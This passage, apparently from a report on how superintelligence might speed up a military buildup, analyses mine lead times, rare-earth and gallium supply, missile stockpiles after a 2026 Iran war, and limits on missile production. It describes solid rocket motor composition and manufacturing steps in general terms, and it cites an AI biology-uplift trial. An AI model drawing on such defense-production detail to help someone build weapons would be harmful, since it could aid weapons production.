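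Accounting for these delays by giving each sector its own lag changes Binder's estimate of economy-wide growth only from 0.63 to 0.68 a year. The delays matter much more to a state with a short lead. If its lead is two years and it starts building a fab on the first day, a 20-month project leaves four months of production, while output is still low. A plant as simple as Tesla's would have a year of production, and one in a converted building, like xAI's, could have more than a year and a half.

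## Minerals and specialty materials

A finished arms plant can't produce anything until the right materials arrive, and some pass through half a dozen other plants first. Geologists find ore and drill to measure the deposit. The owner studies whether a mine would pay, gets permits and builds it. Workers crush and sort the ore into a concentrate, and refiners turn that into a pure metal or compound. Other firms make it into alloys, magnets or castings, and a weapons manufacturer has to test and approve these before using them.

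### How long a new mine takes

The most widely cited figures, from S&P Global, count the years from discovery to first production. *From 6 years to 18 years*, by its analyst Manalo (2025), gives an average of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024. Across all years, the average is 19.1 years in the United States and 15.5 worldwide. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) gives 14 years for 203 operating mines and nearly 30 for 29 planned ones, some with estimated opening dates. The often-quoted 29 years for an American mine, from S&P Global (2024), also includes projects that haven't opened.

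According to the 2026 article, the lead time for planned mines is five times longer than it was in the 1990s. The choice of mines probably exaggerates the rise, because the study covers only mines discovered since 1990, so one that opened in 1999 could have taken nine years at most.

Construction takes up little of the wait. The investment site Crux Investor divides S&P's average of 16.3 years into stages:

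| Stage | Average years | What fills the time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 12.3 | Drilling, analysis, permits, waiting for investors |
| End of studies to start of construction | 1.7 | Financing and construction permits |
| Construction to first production | 2.3 | Physical work |

No figure shows the time spent on permits alone, which falls into both of the first two stages. Projects are also neglected for some of the time. According to Manalo (2024), the Celestial mine in the Philippines took 29 years to open because it changed owners several times and struggled to raise money.

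On these averages, a government that chose a fully studied deposit, paid for the mine and issued every permit immediately would wait 2.3 years instead of 16.3. This requires no superintelligence, but it is still longer than a two-year lead. Robot crews working around the clock might shorten the wait further. Other deposits would take longer. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona lies a kilometer underground, and the mine may not open until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the deposit was discovered. The project cleared its biggest federal hurdle in March 2026 but still needs state permits for water, air and mining waste.

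### Rare-earth magnets

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. Neodymium and praseodymium go into the strongest permanent magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps those magnets working when hot. Weapons makers use the magnets in radars and in the small motors that move missile fins.

Mining is the least concentrated part of the supply chain for rare-earth magnets. According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare Earth Elements*, China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent. It also made 94 percent of the finished magnets, up from about half in 2005. Refiners separate rare earths through long series of chemical baths because the elements are so similar chemically. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium can need up to 40 times as many stages as light ones.

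New refiners and magnet makers outside China can wait several years for equipment. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* reports that only one non-Chinese supplier makes the machines for grain boundary diffusion, a process that puts dysprosium only where a magnet needs it. That supplier's machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. Once the equipment arrives, engineers still spend a long time adjusting the process before the product passes certification.

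A superintelligence could help a great deal here because much of what is missing is knowledge. The IEA lists gaps in the chemical data for separation and in practical experience of making magnets to industry standards. An AI could also design machines that ordinary machine shops could build to replace the scarce ones. It would still have to run the chemical baths and test the magnets to find out whether its designs worked.

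The US government has tried to solve the problem with money. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest in MP Materials, which owns the only American rare-earth mine, and to buy magnets from a large new plant called 10X. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium for ten years, to protect it from cheap Chinese supply.

Refining has grown quickly. MP Materials (2026) reported that it produced 1,018 metric tons of neodymium-praseodymium in the third quarter of 2026, 41 percent more than a year earlier. Its concentrate output fell 3 percent over the same period, so the gain came from refining rather than more mining.

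Magnets have taken longer. MP broke ground on its first magnet plant, in Fort Worth, in April 2022. General Motors finished qualifying the magnets in the third quarter of 2026, and MP expected its first sales in the fourth, about four and a half years after construction began. Shipments will then grow slowly while GM uses up existing supplies and introduces the magnets one vehicle program at a time, according to finanzen.at's *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (2026). The 10X plant should begin commissioning in late 2028, more than three years after the Pentagon deal.

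A Reuters analysis, *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much*, projects that American sources could meet about 95 percent of US demand for magnet rare earths by 2030. The projection assumes every project opens on schedule, which is doubtful given the experience in Fort Worth.

### Gallium, antimony and China's export controls

Gallium goes into the chips that power modern military radars. Antimony hardens lead bullets, helps ignite ammunition and goes into some infrared sensors. China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025 and mined 36 percent of its antimony, according to US estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

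China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in 2024. In December 2024 it banned nearly all exports of these three elements to the United States. The same notice banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users.

In April 2025, China also began requiring export licenses for seven of the heavier rare earths. Magnet exports fell so sharply that some foreign carmakers temporarily stopped production. In October, China announced wider rules that covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi met, it suspended those rules for a year and the general ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026.

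Three days before that deadline, China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The pause on the wider rare-earth rules ends on 10 January, as does the rest of the trade truce.

China's extended suspension of export controls on strategic metals does little for American weapons makers. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on exports to military users stayed in force. A civilian chipmaker can apply for a license to buy Chinese gallium, but a firm that wants it for a US military radar has to find it elsewhere.

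Gallium would be fairly easy to get elsewhere if refiners recovered it from bauxite, the ore of aluminum, which contains about 50 grams of gallium per metric ton on average. The world mines about 450 million tons of bauxite a year, containing more than 20,000 tons of gallium, but annual gallium production is below 1,000 tons. Recovering a tenth of the gallium in that bauxite would more than double world supply without any new mines. Refiners have had little reason to recover it because gallium is a minor by-product and, as the IEA notes, the supply of by-products responds weakly to price. A government could pay for the recovery equipment, but making the ultra-pure gallium that chips require depends on one or two specialized equipment suppliers.

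Antimony is more likely to need a mine. The company behind the Stibnite project in Idaho applied for federal approval in 2016 and received the main approval in January 2025. It started construction that October and planned to begin production in 2028. On that schedule, permitting would take almost three times as long as construction.

### Titanium and superalloys

Jet engines and airframes use titanium because it is strong and light. Titanium is abundant in the Earth's crust, but the metal is hard to make. Producers heat a titanium compound with magnesium for days to get a porous mass called sponge, which they melt into ingots. China makes about two-thirds of the world's sponge. The United States lost its last large sponge plant in 2020 and now imports most of what it needs from Japan.

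Presses then forge the metal into parts. Some of the largest American forgings still come from two 50,000-ton presses built in the 1950s, and a new press of that size would itself need enormous castings and forgings.

Turbine blades are made of superalloys, mostly nickel, which stay strong close to their melting point. A foundry makes a wax model, coats it with layers of ceramic that each have to dry, melts out the wax and pours in the metal. For the best blades, the foundry then draws the mold out of the furnace at a few millimeters a minute, so that the metal hardens into a single crystal. At 3 millimeters a minute, this step takes about an hour for a 20-centimeter blade. The whole process takes weeks, but customers can wait a year or more for a part because two American companies, Howmet and Precision Castparts, make most of the demanding ones.

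AI could shorten that queue by reducing how many castings fail inspection. If half of a foundry's blades fail and better process control prevents four-fifths of those failures, output rises by 80 percent with the same furnaces. A foundry that already passes 90 percent of its blades has little to gain. Switching to a new foundry takes longer because a part's strength depends on how it was made, so the engine maker has to test the new foundry's parts even if their shape and alloy are identical.

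### Stockpiles, scrap and redesign

A stockpile is the simplest protection against a cutoff. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of exposed magnet rare-earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million, which is small compared with the trillions of dollars of production at risk.

In a buildup, however, a stockpile runs down much faster than its label suggests. If a country uses one unit a year now and its use doubles every year, the total used after t years is:

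(2^t − 1)/0.693

A one-year stockpile would then last about nine months. To cover the three years it might take to open a new plant, the stockpile would need to hold ten years' worth of material at the current rate of use. If weapons output rose tenfold at once, the one-year stockpile would last five weeks.

Recycling could help sooner than new mines. The IEA expects it to cut the need for newly mined magnet rare earths by up to 35 percent by 2050. But about three-quarters of recycled material today is factory scrap, nearly all of it in China, where the magnet factories are. Discarded electronics already contain around 50,000 tons of rare earths, but their magnets are small, varied and hard to remove. Robots that could recognize and dismantle any device would make much of this material usable. New plants in France and the United Kingdom recycle magnets with hydrogen, a method that can avoid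 the long chemical separation.

Designs that use less of a scarce material have the best record. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan's government worked with industry to use less, and the country's total demand for rare earths fell to 30 percent below its 2010 level. Replacing rare earth magnets entirely is harder. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their volume. The bigger motor they require can fit in a washing machine but may not fit in a missile fin, and the military would have to qualify the redesigned missile.

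### Materials discovered by AI

A better replacement might be a material that nobody has made yet. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which looked stable enough to be promising. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. They were not working through DeepMind's list, so that number doesn't show what share of the predictions would succeed if tried.

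Researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported at the same time that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the data concluded in 2024 that none of the 41 was new. Neither project reported a material that had qualified for use in any product. Even when a crystal is predicted to be stable, engineers still have to learn how to make tons of it and how it will crack after ten years of vibration before they can make a useful part from it.

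The American company QuesTek used physics-based computer models to design Ferrium S53, a landing-gear steel that first flew on an Air Force jet in 2010, roughly a decade after work began. A superintelligence would probably have found the recipe much sooner, but it would still have needed trial melts and strength tests.

### Why a cheap input can stop a weapon

Binder's model suggests that minerals hardly matter to growth. He estimates that mining costs rise in inverse proportion to ore quality, so halving the metal content of the ore doubles the rock that miners have to process. He then tests what happens if mines need many times more equipment for the same output. Under emergency running, before he adds construction lags, his growth rates are:

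| Ores affected | No change | 10 times the equipment | 20 times the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and others | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Even the worst of these cases lengthens the doubling time only from about 11 months to 13. For dysprosium, one of the scarcest metals he considers, he expects mines to need seven times as much equipment per ton in an economy ten times today's size. Most of that equipment goes to digging up 50 to 100 times as much of the other rare earths, which the economy could store or throw away. The main danger is a threshold that some geologists expect at around 0.1 percent copper in the ore. Below it, the copper atoms would sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

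Defense analysts worry about a different problem, supply cutoffs, which the car industry has already experienced. The IEA calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. Yet in 2025 carmakers halted production because they couldn't get the magnets. A material's price is a good measure of its importance only if buyers can get more of it by paying more. In the long run they can, because high prices pay for new refineries and magnet plants, and Binder's model describes an economy where those plants grow along with everything else. In the first months after a cutoff, paying more doesn't bring more magnets, and carmakers can't finish cars without them.

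The same applies to missiles. If a $1 million missile contains $500 of rare earths, a tenfold increase in their price adds less than half a percent to the missile's cost. But if the factory receives only half the magnets it needs and has no stock or substitute, it can finish only half the missiles.

Whether a magnet shortage would limit a buildup therefore depends on the size of the buildup. Suppose a small drone contains 50 grams of magnets, of which 30 percent is rare earths. A million drones would need 15 tons of rare earths, which a government could easily take from carmakers. A billion drones, the low end of Aschenbrenner's forecast, would need 15,000 tons. The magnet and alloy projects announced outside China by early 2026 would together produce about 18,000 tons a year by 2035.

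## Expanding missile production after the 2026 Iran war

In 2026 the United States fired more than 3,000 of its most advanced missiles in a war with Iran, then ordered replacements much faster than its factories could make them. Replacing those missiles was a small part of what a military buildup would involve. The designs already existed and the production lines were running, so almost all of the delay came after the design work was finished.

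### Missiles used and missiles left

The war began with 39 days of air and missile attacks and paused with a ceasefire on 8 April, but fighting broke out again in July. Missile stocks are secret, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has estimated them several times. Its latest update, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026), was published on 10 November and uses data up to 3 November, according to Interfax's *Пентагон израсходовал запасы критически важных ракет большой дальности*.

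By then US forces had used about two-thirds of their Patriot interceptors, half of their THAAD interceptors and a third of their Tomahawks, according to *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), J News Network's automated news summary of the update. Patriot and THAAD interceptors destroy ballistic missiles in flight, THAAD at higher altitudes. Tomahawks are cruise missiles that ships and submarines fire at land targets up to about 1,000 miles away.

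| Missile | Stock before the war | Stock left | Recent output per year | Planned output per year | Return to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | About 2,200 | 759–827 (late July) | 600–650 | 2,000 by 2030 | Mid-2029 |
| THAAD | 452 | About 250 (late July) | 96 | 400 | Mid to late 2029 |
| Tomahawk | About 3,000 | About 2,000 | Under 200 | Over 1,000 | Late 2030 |

The Patriot and THAAD stocks are CSIS estimates, which Korte (2026) and Winkie and Cohen (2026), in *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle*, reported in July. The Tomahawk stocks are rougher estimates based on the share used and the 1,000 or more missiles fired. In September, Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026) gave the first two replacement dates. In May, Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* calculated the Tomahawk date from planned deliveries.

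CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates US missile stockpiles by adding up the missiles that budget documents list as delivered since fiscal year 2005, assuming that a missile lasts 20 years. It subtracts 5 percent for training and tests, and then the missiles that US forces fired in earlier campaigns or sent to Ukraine. Its estimate of missiles used in the Iran war combines Pentagon statements with data from Gulf countries and past patterns of use. It predicts deliveries using production rates and the usual time between funding and delivery.

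Three people who had seen Pentagon data told Winkie and Cohen that the July estimates were close to the government's own. However, Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* cites a CNN report that the military had used nearly 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors and only about half of its Patriots. The stock of any one missile could therefore differ considerably from the CSIS figure, though every account describes a years-long shortage.

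### Where four years go

The last missile in a year's order arrives about 52 months after Congress provides the money. Park breaks down this time for the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile. The Pentagon expects to take six months to sign the contract for its fiscal 2027 order. The first missile should arrive 36 months after that, and the rest over another 11 months.

Manufacturers used to deliver the first missile of an order after about 24 months. According to CSIS, the wait has grown to 36 months or more because orders have outgrown capacity, so roughly a year of it is queue time at the missile factory and its suppliers. Much of the other two years is probably waiting too, since even a rocket motor takes only weeks to make. A superhuman manager could try to shorten both parts, but if a supplier's machines are already busy all day, better scheduling can only change which orders wait.

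JASSM and Tomahawk are both cruise missiles with warheads of about 1,000 pounds, and US forces fired more than 1,000 of each. Park expected the JASSM stock to recover within a year, but the Tomahawk stock only in late 2030. The Air Force had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, while the military had bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year. The JASSM line was already running at its maximum rate, with large orders on the way. Most of the difference in recovery time is therefore due to past orders and has little to do with how hard the missiles are to design or build.

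CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* concludes that the immediate problem is "not money, but time". That is true of the next two years, but earlier underfunding caused the delay. Missiles delivered in 2026 were funded by budgets from before fiscal 2024. Mergers after the Cold War had also reduced the main aerospace and defense contractors from 51 to 5, and the remaining companies saw spare capacity as waste.

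Funding for the coming years is also uncertain. The Pentagon asked for 3,203 Patriot interceptors in fiscal 2027, but 2,936 of them depended on a separate budget bill with uncertain prospects in Congress, according to CSIS's August paper *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* The war is therefore weak evidence about how fast factories respond to unlimited funding, but much better evidence about where a state would start on the day it got superintelligence, with plants and suppliers sized for the orders of earlier years.

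### Patriot output since 2022

According to CSIS, the need for larger missile stocks became pressing when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Lockheed Martin has since raised output of the current Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, but not dramatically. The company reported delivering 620 in 2025, over 20 percent more than in 2024 and over 60 percent more than in 2023.

In July 2026 Lockheed received a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to reach 2,000 interceptors a year by 2030. Growing from 620 to 2,000 in five years requires an increase of 26 percent a year, or doubling about every three years. If output instead doubled every 1.2 years, as in Binder's fully automated economy, it would exceed 11,000 in 2030. Even the official plan is much slower than an industrial explosion, and so far it covers only capacity. Actual output will be lower if Congress doesn't pay for the interceptors or a part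 runs short.

According to Park, budget documents say the existing PAC-3 MSE tooling could produce at most 2,000 missiles a year with extra shifts. This is about three times the current rate, as one would expect from running three shifts instead of one. If the figure is right, the final assembly line has enough machines, and staff and parts limit its output. The THAAD line already runs at its maximum of 96 a year, so reaching 400 would require new buildings and tools.

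Governments can change who gets missiles much faster than factories can make more. About half of PAC-3 MSE production goes to other countries, and the United States received just 172 Patriot interceptors in fiscal 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). If the United States had kept all 650 interceptors produced each year, it could have replaced the roughly 1,400 it had used by late July in a little over two years without expanding production, but Ukraine and 17 other countries would have had weaker air defenses. The Pentagon has apparently already given American THAAD orders priority over those of allies, moving American deliveries up from 2027 to 2026.

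Faster expansion would make a difference, though. If annual output rises in equal steps from 650 in 2026 to 2,000 in 2030, Lockheed will make about 6,000 interceptors from 2027 through 2030. If a superintelligence got Lockheed to 2,000 a year by 2028, the total would be about 7,300. The extra 1,350 would be nearly as many as US forces had fired by late July.

### Making a rocket motor

Gulf News calls solid rocket motors the biggest constraint on interceptor production. A solid rocket motor is a tube packed with rubbery propellant. Propellants, explosives and their ingredients are called energetics. About 70 percent of a typical solid propellant is ammonium perchlorate, a salt that supplies the oxygen. Aluminum powder is the main fuel, and a liquid rubber called HTPB binds them.

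Chemical plants make ammonium perchlorate by passing electric current through brine and treating the product with an ammonium salt. They then grow crystals, which the motor maker grinds to exact sizes because finer grains burn faster. The American military has depended on American Pacific's Utah plant as its only large source since the company bought the perchlorate business of its competitor Kerr-McGee in 1998. American Pacific opened the Utah plant in 1989, a year after an explosion destroyed its earlier plant in Nevada, so building an energetics plant does not have to take a decade when the process is known and the customer urgently needs the product.

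Dependence on one plant is a bigger problem than the volume of propellant. If a Patriot motor holds 200 kilograms, making 2,000 motors a year takes 400 metric tons, less than the roughly 500 tons that a single Space Shuttle booster carried. Aluminum powder and HTPB are cheap too, but each must meet a tight specification and has few approved suppliers. As with rare-earth magnets, a manufacturer can't make up for a missing ingredient by paying more for the others.

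Workers operate the mixer by remote control from another building, because friction or a spark could set off tons of propellant. Mixing takes several hours. A hardener then starts turning the liquid rubber solid, so the crew has only a few hours to pour the mixture into the insulated motor case. They pour it under vacuum to keep out air bubbles. A metal core in the case leaves a hollow channel down the middle of the propellant, and the shape of that channel controls how the motor burns.

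The filled case then cures in an oven, typically for about a week at around 60°C. A stronger hardener would speed this up but leave less time to pour, and a hotter oven would also speed it up but put more stress on the propellant when it cools. Both can cause cracks. A crack exposes extra surface to the flame, which can raise the pressure until the case bursts. After pulling out the core, technicians therefore X-ray the motor for cracks, bubbles and places where the propellant has come away from the wall. They also fire sample motors from a production lot on a test stand, some hot and some cold.

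The cure limits output less than one might expect. The number of motors in the ovens at any time is:

motors in ovens = motors started per day × days in the oven

If each motor cures for seven days, a factory making 2,000 motors a year has about 38 in its ovens at any time, compared with 12 at 620 a year. It can therefore triple its output without faster chemistry by buying 26 more oven places and 26 more cores. A superintelligence that invented a one-day cure would save six days on a missile that takes about three years to arrive. The factory would also need fewer ovens, but the military would have to qualify the new propellant first.

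Mixing propellant is harder to expand. Safety rules limit how much propellant a building can hold and how close it can stand to the next, so adding mixers takes more land and more buildings. A new design might help most at this step. Engineers have experimented with machines that mix small amounts continuously instead of several tons at once. With less propellant in the mixer, an explosion would be smaller, so the same site could produce more. DARPA's goal of making propulsion systems in days would probably require such a change.

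### A second supplier

Mergers reduced the number of major American solid rocket motor makers from six in 1995 to two by 2017. One of them, now part of L3Harris, was the only source of PAC-3 motors. In August 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements that make Northrop Grumman the second source (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*). Northrop will also make more of the devices that keep the motor from igniting by accident.

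Northrop has made rocket motors for decades, but the military still has to approve its version of this motor. Engineers first match the burn rate with small test motors and then build full-size ones. They shake, heat and cool the full-size motors, age samples in ovens, fire motors on a stand, and finally fly a few on missiles. This commonly takes two to three years, and longer if a motor fails. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell Winkie and Cohen when the new rocket motor deals would produce results.

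A superintelligence could shorten this by predicting how small differences between two factories change the burn, so that the first full-size motor works. It could also run more tests at once if Northrop had the motors and test stands. The aging tests would still take weeks or months unless the military accepted motors before the tests finished. A government in a hurry could do that today, but it would risk discovering years later that part of its stock had gone bad.

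Even with a complete, proven design, starting missile production takes years. In July 2026 President Zelenskyy discussed building PAC-3 interceptors in Ukraine under license, but Defense One (2026) reports that an agreement would not yield usable missiles until 2030. Ukraine would have the drawings and some of the most experienced missile crews in the world, but it would lack the plant, suppliers and approvals.

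### Seekers

The other main bottleneck is the seeker, the radar in the missile's nose that guides it through the last seconds of flight. A PAC-3 MSE destroys a ballistic missile by hitting it directly, so its seeker has to be very accurate. Boeing builds the seekers, and Gulf News reports that Lockheed is placing a $14.7 billion order with Boeing to triple production.

Workers assemble each seeker from specialized chips and other electronics, then calibrate it and test it under heat, cold and vibration. Better management could help more here than in a propellant plant. If half the time in a test chamber is spent retesting failed units, software that finds faulty parts earlier could raise output with the same chambers. A superintelligence might also design a seeker with fewer parts, but it would need flight tests against realistic targets.

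Motor and seeker production have to expand together. If Northrop delivers on time and motor output triples, but seeker output only doubles, Lockheed can finish about 1,300 interceptors a year and the surplus motors go into storage. For a fixed design, the elasticity of substitution between motors and seekers is zero.

The table gives a rough judgment of what could shorten each delay. The first column of answers covers better designs for missiles and processes, and the second covers planning, scheduling and quality control.

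| Delay | Superhuman design | Superhuman management | More plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months to sign a contract | No | Yes, except for political decisions | No |
| A year or more behind earlier orders | Only by avoiding the scarce part | Partly, where machines stand idle | Yes |
| A week of curing | Yes, after qualification | No | No, though more ovens raise output |
| Two to three years to approve a motor supplier | Partly, through fewer failures | Partly, through parallel tests | Partly, with more test stands |
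| Tripling seeker output | Partly, after qualification | Partly, through fewer rejects | Yes |
| Nearly a year to deliver a full order | Partly, with fewer steps per missile | Partly | Yes |

Building more plants is the surest way to shorten the longest waits, and the companies have begun to do so. Lockheed has committed more than $9 billion, L3Harris has committed more than $1 billion for one site in Virginia, and capital spending by the listed companies with framework agreements rose 31 percent in a year. If a superintelligence could finish those plants in half the time, it would probably raise missile output more in the first two years than any improvement to the missiles would.

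### Missiles designed for easy production

That conclusion assumes the military keeps buying the same missiles. CSIS notes that companies designed the Patriot, THAAD and Tomahawk for performance rather than mass production. A designer who prioritized mass production could leave out the parts that cause the queues, and the Pentagon is now trying this with several cheaper weapons.

| Weapon | Price | Performance given up | Status |
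|---|---|---|---|
| LUCAS attack drone | $35,000–55,000 | Warhead of 40 pounds, range of 500 miles | Small numbers used against Iran |
| Barracuda-500M cruise missile | About $216,000 in a 2025 estimate for Taiwan | Warhead of about 100 pounds, range of about 575 miles | First 1,000 due in 2027 |
| Blackbeard hypersonic missile | About $470,000 per prototype | Some range and capability | 50 prototypes ordered in June 2026 |
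| Merops interceptor drone | Under $10,000 | Stops drones, not ballistic missiles | Army has bought 13,000 |
| Cheaper PAC-3 variant | Less than half a PAC-3 MSE, so under $2 million | Unknown until flight tests | Announced in 2026, no reported deliveries |

The Barracuda is the clearest example of design reducing the need for factory capacity. Its maker, Anduril, claims that it takes half as long to build as competing missiles and needs half as many parts and 95 percent fewer tools. If workers can assemble a missile with ordinary tools, production doesn't have to wait for special ones. The Barracuda also needs far less solid propellant than an interceptor because a small jet engine provides most of its propulsion.

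Anduril signed its agreement in May 2026 under a program for 10,000 ground-launched cruise missiles by the start of 2030. It is due to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027, within 19 months of signing, while the first Tomahawk of a new order takes 34 months from contract to delivery. The Air Force plans to request another 27,000 cheap cruise missiles for its aircraft over five years, including more than 5,000 for delivery in 2028. If the companies roughly keep to this schedule, they will show that a change of design can raise missile numbers more than tenfold within a few years, using people and current AI.

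The number and price of the cheap missiles overstate their advantage, however. Ten Barracudas carry as much explosive as one Tomahawk or JASSM. Ten cost about $2.2 million at $216,000 each, and a JASSM costs $2.6 million, so the military saves little per pound of explosive. If all 10,000 ground-launched missiles had 100-pound warheads, they would carry as much explosive as about 1,000 Tomahawks, roughly the number that the United States fired at Iran. Ten small warheads are much better than one large one against radars, trucks and parked aircraft, but any number of them may be useless against a bunker or a bridge.

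LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed drone, is cheaper by either measure. Twenty-five of them carry 1,000 pounds of explosive for about $0.9 to $1.4 million. The program took 18 months from concept to development. LUCAS is also the only new attack weapon in the table that had been used in combat by August 2026. But CSIS reports that the United States had too few to match Iran's salvos. The drones are also slow, which makes them easier to shoot down.

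Design has helped least so far in ballistic missile defense. An interceptor needs a powerful motor to climb fast enough to meet a warhead moving at several kilometers a second, and a good seeker to hit it. The same two parts limit Patriot production. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, finds no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD.

The Missile Defense Agency wants an interceptor for ballistic and hypersonic threats that costs under $750,000, less than a quarter of the $3 million to $4 million that Gulf News gives for a Patriot interceptor. The Army is seeking a family of interceptors for under $1 million each and planned its first live firings for the fall of 2026. It is dividing the missile into sections and buying the rights to each design so that several companies can make the same part. If one of these interceptors works, a superintelligence could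 probably have designed a similar one sooner, and perhaps a much better one. Testing that design would still have required motors, seekers and targets, and existing programs were already competing for all three.

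## Skilled workers and the robots that might replace them

Extra shifts could roughly triple Patriot interceptor output on existing tooling, provided Lockheed and its suppliers can find people to work them. Many jobs in a weapons plant take only weeks to learn. Welders, machinists, electricians and inspectors take much longer to train, and a plant can't make up for a lack of them by hiring more people for the easy jobs.

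| Trade | Typical US training | What is hard to learn from a manual |
|---|---|---|
| Welder | A few months for simple joints, several years for submarine piping | How the molten metal looks and sounds when a weld is going wrong |
| Machinist | About four years | How far a thin part will spring when the clamps come off |
| Electrician | Four to five years | How to trace a fault through a crowded compartment |
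| Inspector | Months for one test method, years to approve procedures | Whether a faint line on an X-ray is a crack or harmless |

People learn most of this on the job from someone who already knows it, so the number of skilled workers also limits how fast a country can train new ones. Suppose each skilled worker can teach one trainee at a time and training takes four years. If nobody retires, the skilled workforce can double every four years. If AI instruction let each skilled worker supervise four trainees and halved the training time, the workforce could grow fivefold in two years. The trainees would still need welding booths, machine tools and metal to practice on.

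A government in a hurry could also hire from civilian industry. The United States has more than 400,000 welders, and most do not make weapons. Better pay would attract some of them, though a welder who repairs trailers would need more training and new tests before working on a submarine. Other countries are short of welders too. According to TechTarget, the German company Siemens is working with the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai on AI for its yards, partly to make up for a shortage of welders and other craftsmen.

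### People directed by AI

A superintelligence could make manual workers more productive before it had robots to replace them. In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar imagine an AI that uses the cameras and microphones on workers' phones to follow their work and advise each person. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Reason given |
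|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2× | Office workers move to manual jobs |

Multiplying the three factors assumes that they are independent, but some top firms do better partly because they hire better workers. Others have newer machines or can charge higher prices, advantages that an AI manager can't provide. Davidson and Hadshar say they are uncertain about all three numbers. They also think AI might help people outperform today's best workers, which would make the first factor larger.

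AI advice can double a worker's output only if most of the gap between average and excellent workers comes from things that advice can fix. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a finding that AI raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices. Customer support should be an easier case than welding, because the AI can write a reply itself but cannot hold a torch.

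The best test of AI help with manual work took place in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without a teacher. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 along with the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

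The study mainly measured how many people finished three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

With only nine successes in total, this result can't rule out a large benefit. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes both Davidson and Hadshar's factor of two and no benefit.

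People struggled partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, which better AI should avoid. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that skills such as keeping cells free of contamination may be easier to show than to describe, and the same is probably true of welding. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photo, so their AI gave advice without any images of their work.

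An AI that watched the work and overlaid instructions on the worker's view might do much better. The US Navy already uses human experts in a similar way. Varela (2025), in *First Augmented Reality Maintenance Systems Operational on Five Ships*, describes a system through which specialists on shore help sailors fix faults that used to wait for a technician's visit. It shows that a person on site can do physical work under a distant expert's guidance, although sailors are already trained and make only occasional repairs. AURA Technologies, in *Augmented Reality (AR) Enhanced Training and Enrichment for Shipyards* (2025), has proposed a trial that would use similar displays to train shipyard novices.

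Such tools are sometimes expected to save only a little time. The Penn State Electro-Optics Center worked on a camera display for welders and calculated that it could be worthwhile if it saved 30 percent of a company's welders 10 percent of their time, or about 3 percent of the time of all its welders.

### Better management and more hands

American shipyards are already testing Davidson and Hadshar's largest factor, better-run firms. At Newport News Shipbuilding, part of the military shipbuilder HII, 2,300 people in 17 workshops do 5,200 jobs a week. Each job draws on 32 sources of data, and about 100 planners organize this information in spreadsheets. According to Defense One's *Task orders and bottlenecks* (2025), the yard planned to have AI direct everyone in the workshops by the end of 2025 and everyone working on the ships a year later. It hoped to raise production by 20 percent.

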